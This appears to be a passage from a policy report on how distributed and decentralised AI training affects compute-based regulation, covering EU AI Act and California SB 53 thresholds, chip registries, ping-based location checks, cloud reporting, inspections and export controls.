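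Someone also has to run the program that combines the updates. In the supercomputer experiment, one central machine stored the shared model and determined which contributions went into it. Rivals training a model together would need an operator they all trust, and each partner should keep its own recent copy of the model and training state so the others could continue training if the operator withdrew.

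Publishing the weights settles most disputes over who may use the model, because anyone can. But contributors then can't charge for exclusive access, and no partner can later take the model back. Open release therefore suits public projects better than companies that need to recover their costs. The partners would still have to decide before training starts who may delay publication if the model turns out to be dangerous.

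## Adapting rules that assume large clusters are visible

Governments may also want a say in whether developers release a dangerous model, and several laws use training compute to decide which developers to supervise. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that compute is useful for regulation because it is detectable, excludable (a government can deny access to it) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy or use unnoticed.

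Distributed training weakens the assumption that a large run needs a large site. How much that matters depends on whether a rule measures the model or the cluster.

### Rules about models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

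California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

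Spreading a run across sites doesn't change its total compute, so it doesn't change these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover a closely related case. When a developer makes a model by averaging several sets of weights, the compute used to produce all of them counts. If 20 replicas each use 6e23 FLOP, the total is 1.2e25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

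Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts toward the total. SB 53 explicitly includes it, and the Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. The organiser of an open network can estimate the total without inspecting anyone's machines, because the guidelines allow the usual formula based on parameters and tokens.

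| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Above 1e23 (EU, general-purpose) | Above 1e25 (EU, systemic risk) | Above 1e26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | Yes | No | No |
| Marin 535B | 2.7e24, planned | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 4 | About 5e26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commission uses the 1e23 figure as a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and summarizing the training data.

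A compute threshold is slightly stricter for distributed runs, because some of their compute makes up for lost quality. Under Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, a run with 20 replicas and 1e25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as an ordinary run with 5.6e24 FLOP.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly affect other parts of the law, for example by setting later deadlines for high-risk systems, and do not include a new compute threshold.

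The threshold may still move. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update because tens of models were about to pass 1e25 FLOP, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on the frontier, but falling compute requirements are a reason to lower it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 1e25 FLOP today would take about 1e24 in two years. The Commission's power to designate individual models helps with this problem if it knows about them.

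### Rules about clusters

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents) with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Cluster size still matters in proposals for international agreements. Barnett describes a plan in which governments ban training above a compute threshold and move all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Distributed training affects this plan because it can make several clusters work as one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled the problem and found a gap in thresholds based on cluster size.

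Rules about models have a different weakness. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer that hides a training run breaks the law wherever its chips are, but the authorities may be less likely to notice if the chips are not at one giant site.

### One company with several sites

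When a company links its own data centres, regulators lose very little oversight. The company is still responsible for the model, and its sites are still large. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that governments could easily track the chip purchases of the few companies able to supply the computing power for a frontier training run. The construction work needed to lay fibre between sites is also hard to hide.

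Rented chips also leave records, since cloud companies already collect data on their customers' usage. Cursor, for example, spread its reinforcement learning across three regions, but its suppliers would still know who had rented the chips.

Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it needs less communication between sites. *Transformer* suggests it might remove the need for large facilities or new fibre, though Epoch AI's Ege Erdil cautioned that this was highly uncertain. So far, the largest known examples have used commercial data centres.

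A cluster rule could cover linked sites by counting all the chips that a company and its affiliates control or rent. SB 53 already combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates' revenue to decide whether the developer is large.

### Networks with many owners

Decentralised training makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a model and who can stop a run. Kryś and colleagues warn that if machines coordinate directly, there might be no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious point at which to intervene. The network could reorganise itself when a machine left, so switching off one contributor would not end the run.

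EU guidance partly addresses who is responsible for a model. When a consortium has a model developed for it and releases the model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though sometimes the consortium itself may be the provider. SB 53 covers anyone who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which could include a small team that starts a run on other people's machines.

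These definitions would probably work for today's networks, where a team such as Covenant AI's still directs the run, but they would be harder to apply to software that nobody controls once it is running. A law could reduce the uncertainty by requiring whoever launches a large open run to register as its coordinator before training starts and to name a successor before leaving.

Current networks also have points where a government could intervene. Covenant-72B relied on Cloudflare's storage, and Pluralis ran the machines that averaged its contributors' updates. A court order to either company could have interrupted training, but might not have ended it. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other members reportedly restarted its projects from public code.

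Timing matters because stopping a training run doesn't delete the model. In most methods that use full replicas, every site has a recent copy. Barnett argues that once a model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that nobody has kept a copy. An authority that wants to prevent a dangerous model therefore has to act during training, or preferably before it. Fines and market restrictions come later and work best against a company with money and customers to lose.

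### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres act as one. The supply chain for chips is also narrow, so authorities can start at the factory.

A chip registry would record each new AI chip's serial number and first owner, then require an update whenever the chip was sold or moved. Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. A registry could still cover most existing computing power quickly, because the largest US owners, SpaceXAI, and Chinese companies together held about 80% of it at the end of 2025. Covering the Chinese share would require China's cooperation.

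The registry would also need to group chips by who controls them, since it is meant to show how much compute one actor could combine. It would not show what the chips were being used for.

#### Counting memory as well as speed

A cluster limit based only on speed leaves out memory. When a training method needs a full copy of the model at a site, the site's memory limits the size of the model it can help train.

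Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it weren't, governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A memory limit wouldn't cover every training method, and it would affect some sites that only run models or do scientific work. It would also need regular review as methods and chips change.

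#### Checking where chips are

Location checks could keep a registry accurate and help to detect smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a comparison of five kinds of check. Only physical inspections and signals known as pings met all four of his team's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

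In a ping check, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. At 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre each way,

**maximum distance in kilometres ≈ round-trip time in microseconds ÷ 10**

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The check works only if each chip's identifying key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart say chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

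Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require such checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and pings among the possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

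*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and applies it to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not create a registry of chips inside the United States. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

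Location checks are more useful for export controls than for detecting a distributed run. They can show that a chip is where its owner says it is, but not whether it is training a model with chips elsewhere.

#### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud records contain more information about use. Ansari rates them as deployable now, because companies already record chip types, chip-hours, power and network use for billing. He also describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

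At the 8-bit rating and 30% utilisation used earlier, 1e25 FLOP takes about 4.7 million H100-hours. A researcher who rents eight H100s for a month uses 5,760 H100-hours, about 0.1% of the total, so a warning system could ignore almost all customers.

No provider can see what a customer uses elsewhere, so governments would need to combine reports from different clouds and require providers to verify who their customers are. Software that recognises training from power and network patterns is less dependable. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but accuracy falls when training is spread across providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against people trying to avoid detection. Cloud reporting also misses chips that companies run for themselves, so governments would need a registry as well.

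#### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors with access to a site can count chips and install cameras using existing technology. Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, rather than "periodic".

Inspectors could also check how a site has used its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a record of its jobs and a verifier reruns some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too little time remains for a forbidden run:

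**unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − what inspectors have verified**

If a site could have done 100 units of work and inspectors verify 97, three remain unexplained. A small remainder at one site is not enough reassurance, because distributed training could use the unexplained compute at many sites together. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained compute at all the sites and compare the total with the threshold.

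Another option is to limit the data that can leave a group of chips, allowing enough to serve text to users but too little to exchange gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising in 2024, but compressed training methods have since made a safe limit harder to set.

Chips that measured their own training compute would give better evidence, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to deploy them widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

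People may notice training that monitoring equipment misses. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Those protections work equally well whether training takes place at one site or twenty, but volunteers in an open network might not count as employees. Extending similar protection to contractors and contributors would be an easy improvement.

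### Whether to restrict chips or links

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Extending these controls to long-distance network equipment would still leave many kinds of distributed training possible, because low-communication pre-training and reinforcement learning can both run over ordinary commercial connections. It would also affect ordinary telecommunications.

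Fast links inside a site are a better target for regulation, since each replica of a large model still depends on them. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could cover these links and chips' memory speed. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

Chips should remain the main target of controls, as Kryś and colleagues conclude, because a run spread across scattered machines still needs as many of them as a run in one cluster. Controls on internal links and memory are useful additions, particularly against attempts to build large systems from chips that fall just below the performance limit.

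Enforcement is the weaker point. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If smuggled chips end up in many small sites, distributed training could make them more valuable, which is another reason to invest in tracking chips.

### Is AI too ordinary to regulate this way?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the whole approach. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "AI" is a general function of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software, rather than a single technology. In a conference abstract, *Rethinking AI Governance*, he adds that no clear line separates governing AI from governing that whole system. He therefore thinks many proposals are unworkable, or would need "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire.

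This objection is strong against attempts to control everything that could run or train a model. Home computers and internet connections have many other uses, and a government that monitored them all would have enormous power over its citizens.

The objection that computing is everywhere is weaker against rules for frontier training, because the chips for a frontier run are scarce and pass through few enough parties to be traced. Distributed training does not make ordinary computers a good substitute for those chips.

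Mueller's argument could become stronger as training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B's, which used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, could match Grok 4 in a little over six years. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than two. That range is too wide for a forecast. Barnett accepts, though, that compute rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Tracking chips can give governments time to prepare other defences, but it may not work indefinitely.

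### Privacy and the burden on small users

Rules that follow distributed training down to ever smaller sites would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

| Measure | What authorities learn | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of large chip owners | Number, owner and location of chips | Chip sellers and large companies |
| Cloud reports above a high threshold | Customer's identity and total use | Cloud companies and their largest customers |
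| Ping checks | A chip's approximate location | Chip makers and foreign buyers |
| Inspections | Equipment and possibly trade secrets | Site operators |
| Monitoring of small clusters | Activity at many minor sites | Universities, hospitals and small firms |
| Searching internet traffic for signs of training | Who exchanges data with whom | Everyone on the network |

Barnett mentions the last measure as a possible response to distributed training but notes that competent adversaries might defeat it. It would be a poor choice for domestic regulation because it intrudes on more people than the other measures do and may still miss the most capable offenders.

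The first two measures are the best place to start. They would cover most of the world's AI chips without exposing anyone's data or code, and individuals and small laboratories could be exempt. Inspections are easier to justify when those records are inconsistent. Monitoring small clusters would make sense only if there were good evidence that they could produce a dangerous model together. A law could require governments to publish that evidence before lowering the limit.
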